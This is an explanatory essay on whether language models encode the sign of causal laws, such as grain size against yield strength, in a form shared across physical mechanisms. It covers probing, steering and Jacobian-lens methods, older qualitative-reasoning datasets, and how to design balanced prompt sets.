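# Whether language models represent causal laws in a form that holds across physical mechanisms

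## The question and the terms it needs

Much of what engineers know about materials consists of directional relations between two quantities. Raising the temperature of a solid increases its diffusivity, a measure of how fast atoms move through it. Enlarging the grains of a metal, the small crystals that make it up, lowers its yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can answer questions about both relations, but it is much less clear what inside the network produces the answers. The network might represent "more of this gives less of that" in one form that applies across many physical processes, or it might store only separate associations.

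The two relations have different formulas and different mechanisms. Diffusivity follows an exponential, D = D₀ exp(−Q/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, Q the energy that atoms need in order to jump, R the gas constant and D₀ a constant of the material. Yield strength follows the Hall–Petch relation, σ = σ₀ + k/√d, where d is the average grain diameter and σ₀ and k are constants of the material. The exponential comes from atoms hopping from site to site, and the square root comes from grain boundaries blocking dislocations, the line defects whose motion lets a metal bend. The relations have little left to compare except the sign of each effect, since D rises with T and σ falls with d.

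A single internal form for both would encode this sign separately from the subject matter. Suppose the network's internal vectors for a diffusion prompt and a grain-size prompt differ in many ways, but the same direction in the vector space separates "output rises with input" from "output falls with input" in both. A researcher who had found that direction using diffusion alone could then use it to read the sign for grain size. If the network instead stores "hotter, faster" and "coarser, weaker" as two unrelated facts, its answers might be just as good, but the researcher would have no shared direction to find. A network can also answer correctly without representing anything like a law, by comparing two numbers in the prompt or favouring the word "lower" after "grain size".

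Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model represents the causal law behind them. CausaLab is a synthetic laboratory in which language-model agents run experiments on a hidden causal system and are scored on both the task and the mechanism they recover. Its project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, reports that the best agents can predict the right answer even when they have recovered the wrong mechanism. That finding concerns the theories the agents arrive at, and learning what their internal vectors contain requires examining the vectors directly.

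### Reading and altering hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates every vector in turn, partly with information from other tokens, so the vector for "strength" becomes different in a sentence about coarse grains than in one about fine grains. A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. Researchers choose which token and layer to examine. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), for instance, took hidden states from the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the position of the answer, at five depths from layer 0 to layer 28.

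A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. The researcher collects hidden states from many prompts, labels each one (say, "rises" or "falls"), and fits a set of weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the label of the hidden state h. If the sign also matches the labels on prompts not used in the fitting, the hidden states contain the property in an easily accessible form.

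How impressive that is depends on how much the wording of the prompts reveals. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used physics prompts in several renderings that all had the same correct answer, and tried to predict from a model's hidden states, before it wrote anything, whether its output was sensitive to the rendering. A probe at layer 18 of a Qwen model scored 0.760 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.651, more than half as far above chance as the probe. The probe's 95% interval, 0.675 to 0.838, lies above the classifier's score, so the probe probably detected something beyond the wording, though perhaps not much.

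Unlike probing, which only reads the hidden state, two other methods change it and observe the effect on the answer. In steering, the researcher picks a vector v and a strength α, replaces h with h + αv in the middle of the model's run, and lets the run continue. The vector might be a probe's weights or the average difference between two groups of hidden states; *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes steering along vectors that each correspond to one word of the vocabulary. If positive and negative α shift the answer in opposite ways, the model's later computation is responding to the direction of v.

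In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, and copies it into the model's run on another prompt. Patching is less artificial than steering because the model itself produced the inserted vector. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that some researchers also use the term for deleting or averaging activations. They reserve "interchange intervention" for fixing internal variables at the values they would take under a different input. Below, "patching" means an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues also point out that every number in a network can be measured and changed exactly, an advantage that researchers studying brains or economies don't have.

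### Laws and the mechanisms behind them

A mechanism is the physical process behind a relation, such as diffusion, thermal expansion or grain-boundary strengthening. Law orientation is how the output quantity responds to the input quantity: direct if it rises with the input, inverse if it falls as the input rises, and neutral if it does not respond. A prompt also contains a stated change, the direction (up or down) in which the input moves. The physical outcome is the resulting direction of the output, which is law orientation multiplied by stated change.

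Orientation belongs to a relation, not to a whole mechanism or the name of a quantity. Within diffusion, a higher temperature raises diffusivity, while a higher activation energy Q lowers it. Larger grains weaken a metal at room temperature, but near its melting point they can make it more resistant to creep (slow deformation under a steady load), because atoms have further to travel between grain boundaries. A model that only associated "larger grains" with "weaker" would predict the wrong effect on creep.

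So a law is distinct from the mechanism that realises it, and philosophers can explain what makes a relation law-like without naming the mechanism. Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a successful explanation shows what would happen to one thing if an intervention changed another. An intervention on X, in his sense, comes from outside the system and changes X in such a way that any change in Y is due entirely to the change in X. Heating a sample in a furnace is an intervention on its temperature, provided that the furnace does not also contaminate the sample. A generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold under certain interventions.

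Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can hold within a domain while failing outside it. The Hall–Petch relation, by which a metal gets stronger as its grains get smaller, holds over a wide range of grain sizes, but in many metals the strengthening stops, and can reverse, once the grains shrink to some ten or twenty nanometres. Other dependences depend on circumstances that have nothing to do with the quantities involved. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, an introduction to the idea, describes a hypothetical, deeply racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who are illiterate as a result. Literacy really does depend on skin colour there, but it would not in a society that let everyone go to school.

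Woodward's account is about relations in the world, but psychologists have asked whether people's mental representations have the same stability. In their 2025 preprint *Productive causation and compositionality*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas define an invariant causal representation as one that captures how two variables relate regardless of the system they are in. They trace the idea to Patricia Cheng's 1997 work, among others. In that tradition, a cause has a "power" to produce its effect, which stays the same when the surroundings change, even though the observed frequencies change.

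Suppose a cause has power 0.5. If nothing else can produce the effect, introducing the cause raises the effect's probability from 0 to 0.5. If other causes already produce the effect half of the time and act independently of this one, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The rise is now 0.25, half as large as before, although the cause's power is unchanged. Someone who had memorised the size of the first rise would therefore mispredict the new setting, but could predict it correctly by using the cause's power.

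Quillien and colleagues make the same point with toy machines built from nodes and wires. A generative wire switches a node on, and a preventative wire keeps it off. The standard formal description of such a machine is a structural causal model, which gives each variable an equation in terms of its causes. Suppose node E has only one wire, a preventative one from node P. E is off whatever P does, so the model reduces to E := 0, and P drops out of it. If a generative wire from a node A is then added, P matters, because E is on only if A is on and P is off. This change can't be predicted from E := 0, but it can be predicted by someone who knows that the wire from P is preventative and how wires combine.

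The preprint then tests whether people draw on this richer kind of knowledge. In its first experiment, participants learned how a node E behaves alone and how it behaves with a second node A wired to it. They then chose whether A's state *caused*, *allowed* or *prevented* E's state, or made no difference to it. The experimenters varied whether E was on or off in the machine being judged, and what E does alone. Changing what E does alone does not change the structural causal model of the two-node machine, so if people judge from that model, the change should not affect their answers. Quillien and colleagues found a systematic effect over a series of such experiments. They offer it as proof of principle that people, at least sometimes, judge from causal laws more general than a model of one system. The evidence comes from verb choices about artificial machines, but it fits this view well.

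It does not quite answer the question about language models, though. Cheng's causal power is the invariance of one relation while its surroundings change. A shared representation of "inverse" would have to cover relations that involve different quantities and different physical processes. The toy machines have such a representation by construction, since every preventative wire is the same symbol and enters the same rule. Quillien and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that human minds represent prevention in general that way. Whether a language model represents inverse relations in general that way is an empirical question, and the human findings give little reason to expect one answer over the other.

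### Five claims of rising strength

"The model represents the law" can mean several things, and most disagreement about the evidence is likely to come from sliding between them. In rising order:

1. The mechanism's concept is readable. From a hidden state, an observer can tell that a text concerns grain boundaries and not, say, thermal expansion.
2. The orientation is readable within one mechanism. A probe fitted on diffusion prompts can tell, on fresh diffusion prompts, whether the output rises or falls with the input.
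3. The same readout works on unseen mechanisms. The diffusion probe, with its weights frozen, also gets grain size and yield strength right.
4. The model uses it to answer. Changing what the probe reads changes the answer in the way the law would predict.
5. It holds wherever the law holds and stops where the law stops.

The vocabulary of a paragraph about grain boundaries identifies its topic but not the sign of a causal effect, that is, whether increasing one quantity raises or lowers another. Even a probe that recovers the sign within diffusion may have learned only to tell the word "temperature" from the words "activation energy", which would not help it with prompts about grains.

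That kind of failure is easy to find in practice. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* gave Qwen records of controlled actions and their effects, and asked whether an effect was direct or delayed. A linear decoder on the last layer recovered a good deal about the mechanism on the kind of records it was fitted on. On a held-out change of mechanism, the paper reports scores of 0.583 for this decoder and 0.250 for a non-linear one. The result shows that success within one mechanism is poor evidence of success on the next, but it does not show that orientation in physics fails to transfer, because the records were not about materials.

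Showing that a model uses information requires different evidence from showing that the information is present, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes readouts that translate hidden states into likely output words as observational, and says that they do not establish causal mechanisms by themselves. Steering and patching can provide causal evidence, but the choice of intervention matters. Geiger and colleagues explain that ablation, which deletes or scrambles part of a hidden state, can show that a model relies on a concept without showing how. To support the claim that a model uses an *orientation*, an intervention has to flip the answer in the right direction for both direct and inverse relations, rather than push every answer towards "higher".

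The ordering reflects ambition rather than strict logic. A model could use an orientation to answer diffusion questions even if no probe transferred to other mechanisms, and a probe could transfer perfectly while reading something the model does not use. A representation should be called mechanism-general only if it has the same form and the same use under mechanisms on which the probe was not fitted.

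The hardest part is representing a law's scope. A representation that gave "larger grains, weaker metal" for five-nanometre grains, or for creep, would be applying the rule outside its scope. In *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021) studied how people decide whether a new situation falls under an old causal law or a new one, by having participants generalise from one or several interactions between pairs of objects. A matching test for a language model would include neutral relations, where a change in the input should not change the output, and cases on either side of a law's boundary.

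### The study that asks most directly

*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to answer the question. Markus Buehler, who works on the mechanics of materials at MIT, is its sole author and posted it as a preprint on 22 July 2026. He studied gemma-4-E4B-it, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download and inspect. He makes three claims. The first is that concepts of mechanisms can be read from individual hidden states, partly with the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into the words it makes the model more likely to say later. The second is that law orientation is clearer in the change between the hidden states of two carefully matched prompts than in either state alone. The third is that selected internal representations causally control the model's answers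 to engineering questions. If all three are right, they bear on everything in the list above up to use, but Buehler does not claim that the representation stops where a law stops. A preprint by one author on one small model is weak evidence about language models in general, but other researchers can readily check the work because Buehler's fitted lenses and vectors are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

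## Prompts that separate a stated number from a physical outcome

A prompt about a physical law typically states how an input changes and asks what happens to an output. When the two move in the same direction, a model can answer correctly by comparing the input's two values, and a researcher who probes its hidden states may mistake that comparison for a representation of the law. Researchers can address this by including laws in which the output falls as the input rises, so that the comparison gives the wrong answer, and can use simple arithmetic to work out how many such laws a test needs.

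### The arithmetic of signs

The stated change is s (+1 for up, −1 for down). The law's orientation, o, is the sign of the slope of the output against the input when everything else stays fixed (+1 for direct, −1 for inverse, 0 for neutral). The physical outcome is y = o × s, where 0 means no change. If the output rises to a peak and then falls as the input increases, o is +1 before the peak and −1 after it.

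If every law in a test is direct, then o is always +1, y equals s, and a probe that only compares the two numbers in the prompt scores 100%. If the test mixes direct and inverse laws, the same probe is right on every direct law and wrong on every inverse one, so its score is the share of direct laws. It scores 50%, no better than chance, when half of the laws are direct, and 80% when 80% are, even though it contains no physics. With 20 direct, 20 inverse and 20 neutral laws, it is right a third of the time.

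A model that has learned only the orientation also scores 50% when the set has equal numbers of direct and inverse laws. For example, if it produces "lower" whenever grain size comes up, its output is correct for coarsening and wrong for refinement. In a balanced set, neither s nor o alone helps to predict y.

### A worked example

In the Hall–Petch relation, the part of the yield strength that depends on the grain diameter d is k/√d. If k is 0.5 MPa·√m, a realistic order of magnitude for a steel, then for grains of 10 micrometres √d is about 0.00316 √m and the contribution is 0.5/0.00316, or about 158 MPa. For grains of 40 micrometres, the contribution halves to about 79 MPa, because quadrupling the diameter doubles its square root. The constant σ₀ adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the sign of the change.

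The same two numbers can appear in a direct law. A one-metre steel bar with an expansion coefficient of 12 millionths per kelvin lengthens by 0.12 mm when it warms by 10 K and by 0.48 mm when it warms by 40 K. They can also appear in a neutral law. Elastic modulus is stress divided by strain, and strain is the stretch as a fraction of the original length. Under the same load, a steel specimen 40 mm long stretches four times as far as one 10 mm long with the same cross-section, but the strain is the same, so the modulus stays at about 200 GPa.

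| Relation | Input | Output | s | o | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain size and strengthening | 10 to 40 µm | 158 to 79 MPa | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grain size and strengthening | 40 to 10 µm | 79 to 158 MPa | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Warming and expansion | 10 to 40 K | 0.12 to 0.48 mm | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Warming and expansion | 40 to 10 K | 0.48 to 0.12 mm | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Specimen length and modulus | 10 to 40 mm | 200 GPa throughout | +1 | 0 | 0 |
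| Specimen length and modulus | 40 to 10 mm | 200 GPa throughout | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the numbers gives the right answer only in the two rows about warming. A model that gets all six rows right must be using some information about the laws, although it could have memorised the three orientations separately.

### Why a linear probe can't simply combine the two signs

A linear probe with access to both s and o can't work out y, because it can add its inputs but not multiply them. Leaving the neutral laws aside, the output falls when either the input falls or the law is inverse, but not both. This relation is an "exclusive or", which no linear threshold can capture.

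The proof takes a few lines. A linear probe on s and o computes w₁s + w₂o + b and predicts a rise if the result is positive. To be right in every case, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 (the input rises, the law is direct)
- −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 (the input falls, the law is inverse)
- w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 (the input rises, the law is inverse)
- −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (the input falls, the law is direct)

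Adding the two conditions for a rise gives 2b > 0, and adding the two for a fall gives 2b < 0, so no linear rule can satisfy all four. A linear rule can satisfy three of them. For example, "predict a rise if s + o − 1 is positive" fails only when the input falls under an inverse law. The highest score a linear rule on s and o can reach on a balanced set is therefore 75%.

This limit applies to a probe whose only inputs are s and o. A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and if any direction among them happens to track the product s × o, a linear probe can decode y directly from it, even if the model has not worked out any physics.

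Unless the points are specially arranged, a linear probe with d coordinates and an offset can reproduce any labelling of up to d + 1 points. Forty laws with two prompts each give only 80 points, so if the probe has 79 or more coordinates, a perfect score on the prompts used to fit it is not evidence that the model represents the laws.

The other reason is harder to rule out because it can also hold on fresh prompts. Suppose a model stores the sign s along a direction u, but that direction tilts slightly with the law's orientation o. The hidden state then contains s(u + εov), where ε is a small number and v is the direction of the tilt. This expands to su + ε(so)v. Since the product so equals the outcome y, a probe along v can read the outcome even though the model stored only s.

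Something like this seems to occur in practice. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online discussion, describes experiments on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B in which probes recovered the exclusive or of two features even when the model had no evident use for the combination. One participant suggested that, roughly as described above, the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. But in a preliminary attempt on a different model, another participant read each feature with over 90% accuracy and their exclusive or with at most 75%, which a linear rule can achieve from the two features alone.

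A sensible control is to fit a second probe to a product with no physical meaning, such as the stated change multiplied by a number that depends on whether the prompt calls the sample A or B. If a probe can read that product as easily as y, then reading y is little evidence that the model represents an outcome.

### From process theory to question sets

Reasoning with signs instead of equations is much older than language models. It was central to qualitative physics, a branch of AI that tries to predict how physical systems behave from incomplete information. Forbus published "Qualitative process theory" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1984. The theory includes a relation called qualitative proportionality, which is the same idea as law orientation. The relation specifies whether one quantity goes up or down when another goes up, whatever the exact formula.

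Tafjord, Clark and colleagues used the idea to test language understanding in *QuaRel* (2018). They write q+ for a positive relation and q− for a negative one, so q−(friction, speed) means speed falls as friction rises. Crowdworkers wrote 2,771 short two-choice story questions. In one, a toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the reader has to say which surface has more resistance. The rules behind the stories cover 25 relations between 19 properties, according to *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships* (2019).

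Word association did not solve the stories. Choosing the option whose words most often occur with those of the question scored 50.5%, and searching a large body of text for the answer scored 48.6%, both at chance. The best system that Tafjord and colleagues built scored 68.7%, but it used its neural network only to translate each story into symbols. A separate rule engine held the relations and worked out the answer. QuaRel therefore provided a way to ask about orientation, but its results did not show that a network could represent it.

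*QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed rules with 400 ordinary sentences, such as one stating that more pollutants mean poorer air quality. Crowdworkers wrote questions about these sentences, then flipped each question so that its correct answer switched, for example by changing "more rain" to "less rain". A version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, trained on general science questions scored 76.0% on the original questions and 33.2% on the flipped ones. A model that chose the same option both times would get one question in each pair right, so its two scores would add up to 100. BERT's scores add up to 109, which suggests that it mostly chose the same option despite the flip. The average score alone, 54.6%, would have looked like guessing.

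In QuaRTz, 2,772 of the 3,864 questions involve a positive relation, so assuming that more of one quantity always means more of the other would give the right orientation in 72% of them. Tafjord and colleagues checked for this by rebalancing the relations for a model that answered without the background sentences. The model had scored 68.8%, and they report that the result stayed about the same.

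Neither dataset has a neutral answer, but *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) does. Crowdworkers drew graphs from paragraphs about processes such as beach erosion, using a plus or a minus to connect one change to another. The answer to a question about two changes is the product of the signs along the path between them, or "no effect" if the changes are unrelated. The same rule works for chains in materials science. Annealing a metal means holding it at a high temperature. Raising that temperature makes the metal's grains grow more, and larger grains lower its yield strength. The signs are +1 and −1, so by this route hotter annealing weakens the metal.

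Tandon and colleagues also tested the rule "more goes with more", which scored 76.31% on questions about changes within the paragraph but only 0.27% when the right answer was "no effect". Like that rule, number comparison always predicts a change, so it would fail on neutral laws.

Many of WIQA's neutral questions can probably be answered from the mismatch of topics alone. Each asks how a change taken from a different paragraph, such as more wildfires, would affect something like erosion by the ocean. Without seeing the paragraph, BERT answered 84.18% of these correctly, compared with 60.32% for changes within the paragraph and 43.74% for outside changes that did matter. Specimen length and elastic modulus make a better neutral pair because both belong to the same tensile test, so a reader has to know the physics to see that one doesn't affect the other.

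Flipped questions are a special case of a general method. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset creators make small edits to test items, usually to change the right answer. A model earns credit for consistency only if it gets the original item and all its edited versions right. They did this for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

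Scoring by clusters suits physical laws well. Each cluster combines a direct law and an inverse law, each with a rising and a falling input, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16. Number comparison never does because it fails on the inverse law, and a model that ignores the stated change never does either. The best linear rule on s and o always gets one of the four wrong, so it scores 75% when each prompt counts separately and zero on these clusters.

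Even a perfect score would not confirm that a model follows the right boundary between answers, because the edits cover only some of the possible cases. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can only show that a model fails to follow it.

The scores from 2018 and 2019 are too old to show what current models can do, but the test designs are still useful. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025) uses QuaRTz to test a system that combines a large language model with symbolic rules.

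Recent work on materials has mostly aimed for realism. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026) stresses that several mechanisms act at once in a real material and that their relative contributions change with processing. On one of its tasks, 11 leading models succeeded between 13.5% and 19.0% of the time. Such a benchmark is closer to an engineer's work, but a low score can't show whether a model got a law's orientation wrong or misjudged which mechanism dominates. The closest successor to the older sign tests is the set of 60 direct, neutral and inverse laws that Buehler used, in which paired prompts differ only in the direction of the input.

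### Building a set of prompts

A researcher can build the test from matched pairs of prompts. In the first prompt of one pair, the researcher tells the model that the average grain diameter of a steel rises from 10 to 40 micrometres and asks what happens to its yield strength. The second prompt is identical except that the diameter falls from 40 to 10. Because the two prompts share a topic, style and length, none of these can explain a difference between the answers or the hidden states. Comparing a prompt about grains with one about diffusion would not rule out those explanations.

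Every law gets such a pair, and the set contains as many inverse laws as direct ones, so comparing the numbers gives no advantage. The set also includes neutral laws, in which changing the input should not affect the output. These help identify a probe that returns a strong positive value whenever the input rises. With only direct and inverse laws, the probe's errors on the inverse ones might look like a failure to learn those laws. A strong positive value for specimen length and modulus, where the modulus should not change, is a clearer sign that the probe is reading the stated change in the input.

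The order of the numbers can still reveal the direction of change. The larger number comes second in "from 10 to 40" and first in "from 40 to 10", so a model could track its position without representing an increase. The researcher can break this link by putting the final value first in some prompts, as in "the grain diameter is now 40 micrometres; it was 10", where the input rises but the larger number comes first. Using both orders for increases and decreases prevents the model from inferring the direction from the larger number's position.

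Answer letters can also be confounded with the physical outcome. If A always means "higher" and B always means "lower", a probe that seems to detect the outcome may only be detecting which letter the model is about to produce. Swapping the options in half of the prompts separates the letter from the outcome and also shows whether the model is biased toward A. Another solution is to leave out the options when recording hidden states, as Buehler did when analyzing their geometry.

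Mixing units in a prompt separates a comparison of numerals from a comparison of physical sizes. For example, a grain diameter that goes from 10 micrometres to 0.04 millimetres has increased fourfold, although 0.04 is the smaller numeral. The researcher should also vary the magnitudes so that no particular number goes with one law or one answer, while keeping the values in the range where the law holds.

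Unit conversions can cause a model that knows the law to misread the change. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested language models on familiar tasks under altered rules, such as addition in base 9. To check that the model had understood the altered rule, they added a much simpler question, which in the base-9 case was to give the next whole number after a given one. The equivalent for a materials prompt is to ask whether the grain diameter went up or down. If the model gets this wrong, its answer about yield strength is little evidence of how it represents the law.

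So far, the words can still give away the orientation. If "grain size" occurs only in inverse laws, a classifier that sees nothing but the text can learn to link the two. The best protection is to use the same quantity in laws of different orientation. Specimen length is ideal for this. Take a steel rod with a cross-section of 10 square millimetres and increase its length from 10 to 40 mm. Under a load of one kilonewton:

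- its total stretch grows from 5 to 20 micrometres, a direct law
- its stiffness, the load needed per millimetre of stretch, drops from 200 to 50 kilonewtons, an inverse law
- its elastic modulus stays at 200 GPa, a neutral law

The words "specimen length" no longer predict anything. Outputs can vary in the same way. For example, yield strength falls as grain size increases but rises with the density of dislocations, because dislocations hinder each other's movement.

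Lexical controls then measure how well the wording still predicts the answer. One control is a text-only classifier like the one in *Confidence Without Cause*, and the probe has to score higher than this classifier. Another control keeps the numbers and direction words in the prompts but replaces the physical quantities with empty labels. For example, "quantity P" rises from 10 to 40, and the question is about "quantity Q". These prompts have no correct answer, so if the hidden-state measure still gives a definite direction, the wording is producing it.

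How the researcher divides the prompts between fitting and testing matters as much as the prompts themselves. A random division would put some grain-size prompts on each side, and the probe could memorise that grain size is inverse. Keeping all prompts about one law on the same side rules out this explanation. Researchers took similar precautions with the older datasets. Tafjord and colleagues kept all QuaRTz questions from one background sentence together, and Tandon and colleagues tested on topics absent from training. QuaRel included a harder test, in which a parser had to handle questions about a property missing from its training questions. On the questions about friction, Tafjord and colleagues report 61.0% for unseen properties and 66.2% for familiar ones. However, the parser received a short list of words for each new property, and the rule engine supplied the relations, so this tested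 the transfer of language rather than laws.

Two directions, two number orders, two option orders and two choices of units give 16 prompts per law, or 640 prompts for 40 direct and inverse laws. These prompts are not independent trials, because those about the same law are likely to succeed or fail together. If each law counts as one trial, guessing would score between about 35% and 65% in 95% of experiments, so a score of 60% on 40 unseen laws could easily occur by chance.

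Finally, the researcher has to know that the answer key is right. Crowdworkers often disagree about questions like these. In WIQA, five people answered each test question independently, and Tandon and colleagues discarded the 12% on which fewer than three agreed. For physical laws, a short program can label the questions more reliably. It stores each law as a formula, calculates the output for the old and new inputs with everything else fixed, and takes the sign of the difference, counting zero as neutral. If the model's answer then differs from the key, careless labeling is unlikely to be the cause.

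The program also detects laws whose orientation depends on the starting point. In many aluminium alloys, tiny particles strengthen the metal more as they grow, up to a certain size, and less beyond it, so a single label for the whole relation would be wrong for some prompts. But the program can't check whether a formula applies. Given a grain diameter of five nanometres, it would return about 7,000 MPa of Hall–Petch strengthening, even though the relation fails at that size in many metals. Someone who knows the material has to set the limits of each law by hand.

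## Concepts and number comparisons in a single hidden state

The simplest way to interpret hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, is to examine them one at a time. Buehler reports that single states contain enough information about topic to identify most of the mechanisms he tested. This approach worked much less well for laws. When he looked for physical organisation among the states from 72 other prompts, he found a pattern that could be explained equally well by a comparison of the numbers in the prompts.

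### Turning a hidden state into words

A language model already has a way to turn a vector into words, because it has to do so after its last layer. It rescales the final vector to a standard size, an operation written "norm", and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The direct readout, which researchers usually call the logit lens, applies the same steps to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

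direct(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The researcher then sorts the tokens by probability and reads the top of the list, which might include "grain" and "crystal" for a text about grain boundaries.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this method assumes a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output. But the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix the information. Suppose a model has only two numbers per state and its output matrix links (1, 0) to "grain" and (0, 1) to "heat". If the later layers swap the two numbers, a middle state of (1, 0) will push the model towards "heat", but the direct readout will return "grain".

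Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. The idea is to nudge one number in the hidden state very slightly and measure how every number in the final-layer vector responds. The ratio of each response to the nudge is a derivative, and the table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian matrix. It differs from one prompt to the next, and from one token to the next, because the network is not linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over token positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is one matrix J per layer:

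J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

In the toy model, J is the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly returns "heat". If J leaves every vector unchanged, the lens gives the same result as the direct readout.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model has to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the tuned lens tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. That would be a serious drawback here, since the question is what the model represents before it produces "higher" or "lower".

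The other two differ less in practice than their mathematics might suggest. According to Gurnee and colleagues, they agree closely in the last several layers, and the direct readout recovers much of the same content in earlier layers, though less reliably. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared them on Minerva-7B by counting the prompts on which each detected a word that the model suppressed. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the direct readout found 21. Between 35% and 61%, the counts were 23 and 20.

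Layer depth matters for reading both concepts and number comparisons. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and that they turn into predictions of the next token in the last few. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this late change among the lens's limitations. A readout of "lower" near the end of the network may therefore be only the answer the model is about to give.

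### What the averaging loses

Averaging removes details specific to individual prompts, as intended. But the effect of a stated change on the answer depends on the prompt, because the same change has opposite outcomes under direct and inverse laws.

To see what happens to such information, suppose that some direction u in the hidden state represents "the input rises". In a prompt about a direct law, adding u raises the model's score for "higher" by one unit. In a prompt about an inverse law, it lowers that score by one unit. If a share p of the prompts used to fit the lens involve direct laws and the rest inverse ones, the average effect is

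p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.5 the average is zero, so the lens can't detect u, although u affects the answer in every prompt. With p = 0.8 the average is 0.6, so the lens associates u with "higher" even when the prompt is about grain size and the model is about to answer "lower". This problem disappears once the model has combined the stated change with the law and stored the physical outcome. An outcome of "falls" supports "lower" whatever the law, so its effect remains after averaging. The lens is therefore better suited to finding outcomes than the changes and laws that determine them.

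Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, developed the general version of this argument. They showed that the strength with which the lens registers a direction is the product of three factors:

- how large an effect a nudge along the direction has on the final layer, on average
- how steady the effect is across later tokens
- how consistent the effect is across contexts

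A direction whose effect reverses between contexts scores badly on the last factor. They give the statement "today is opposite day" as an example of a context that would change how a model processes everything else.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to predict sequences with known hidden causes. In one experiment, a "key" in the sequence sometimes reversed how a hidden cause appeared. For an ideal predictor, consistency across contexts is 1 if the key never reverses anything, 0.75 if it does so an eighth of the time, and 0 if it does so half of the time, matching 2p − 1. The lens ranked the causes in the same order in the trained transformers. However, the cause that should have scored 0 scored much higher, so a real network may convert some context-dependent information into a more consistent form. These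 were only toy models, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to Gemma.

The averaged Jacobian may also not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the mean could look quite different from the individual Jacobians. But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a known theorem to show that if hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit from the hidden state to the final layer. Otherwise the average and the slope can differ systematically.

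For example, if a network carries a single number and its final value is the cube of the present value h, the derivative is 3h². When h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is 3, and the best-fitting straight line also has a slope of 3. When the values of h cluster tightly around −1 and +1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1 because the cubes are also about −1 and +1. Ostrow and colleagues point out that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

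The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It assigns one direction to each token, so a concept without a single-token name can only appear in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately. "Grain-boundary strengthening" would presumably be split the same way.

### Identifying mechanisms from fifty descriptions

In his first experiment, Buehler applied both readouts to 50 held-out descriptions of materials. He fitted three Jacobian lenses independently and found that they reproduced one another's rankings of the relevant concepts. A word such as "diffusion" that ranks high for a text under one lens tends to rank high under the others.

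This check is useful because a lens is an average over a sample of prompts, and a different sample gives a somewhat different matrix. Agreement suggests that the ranks don't depend on the particular sample, but it can't rule out an error that all three lenses share, such as the loss of directions whose effects change with context. A developer called solarkyle has released a lens for the same Gemma model in *jspace lenses*, fitted on just 100 passages from Wikipedia, which would allow a more independent check. If that lens gave similar ranks on Buehler's descriptions, it would be stronger evidence that the result doesn't depend on how he did the fitting.

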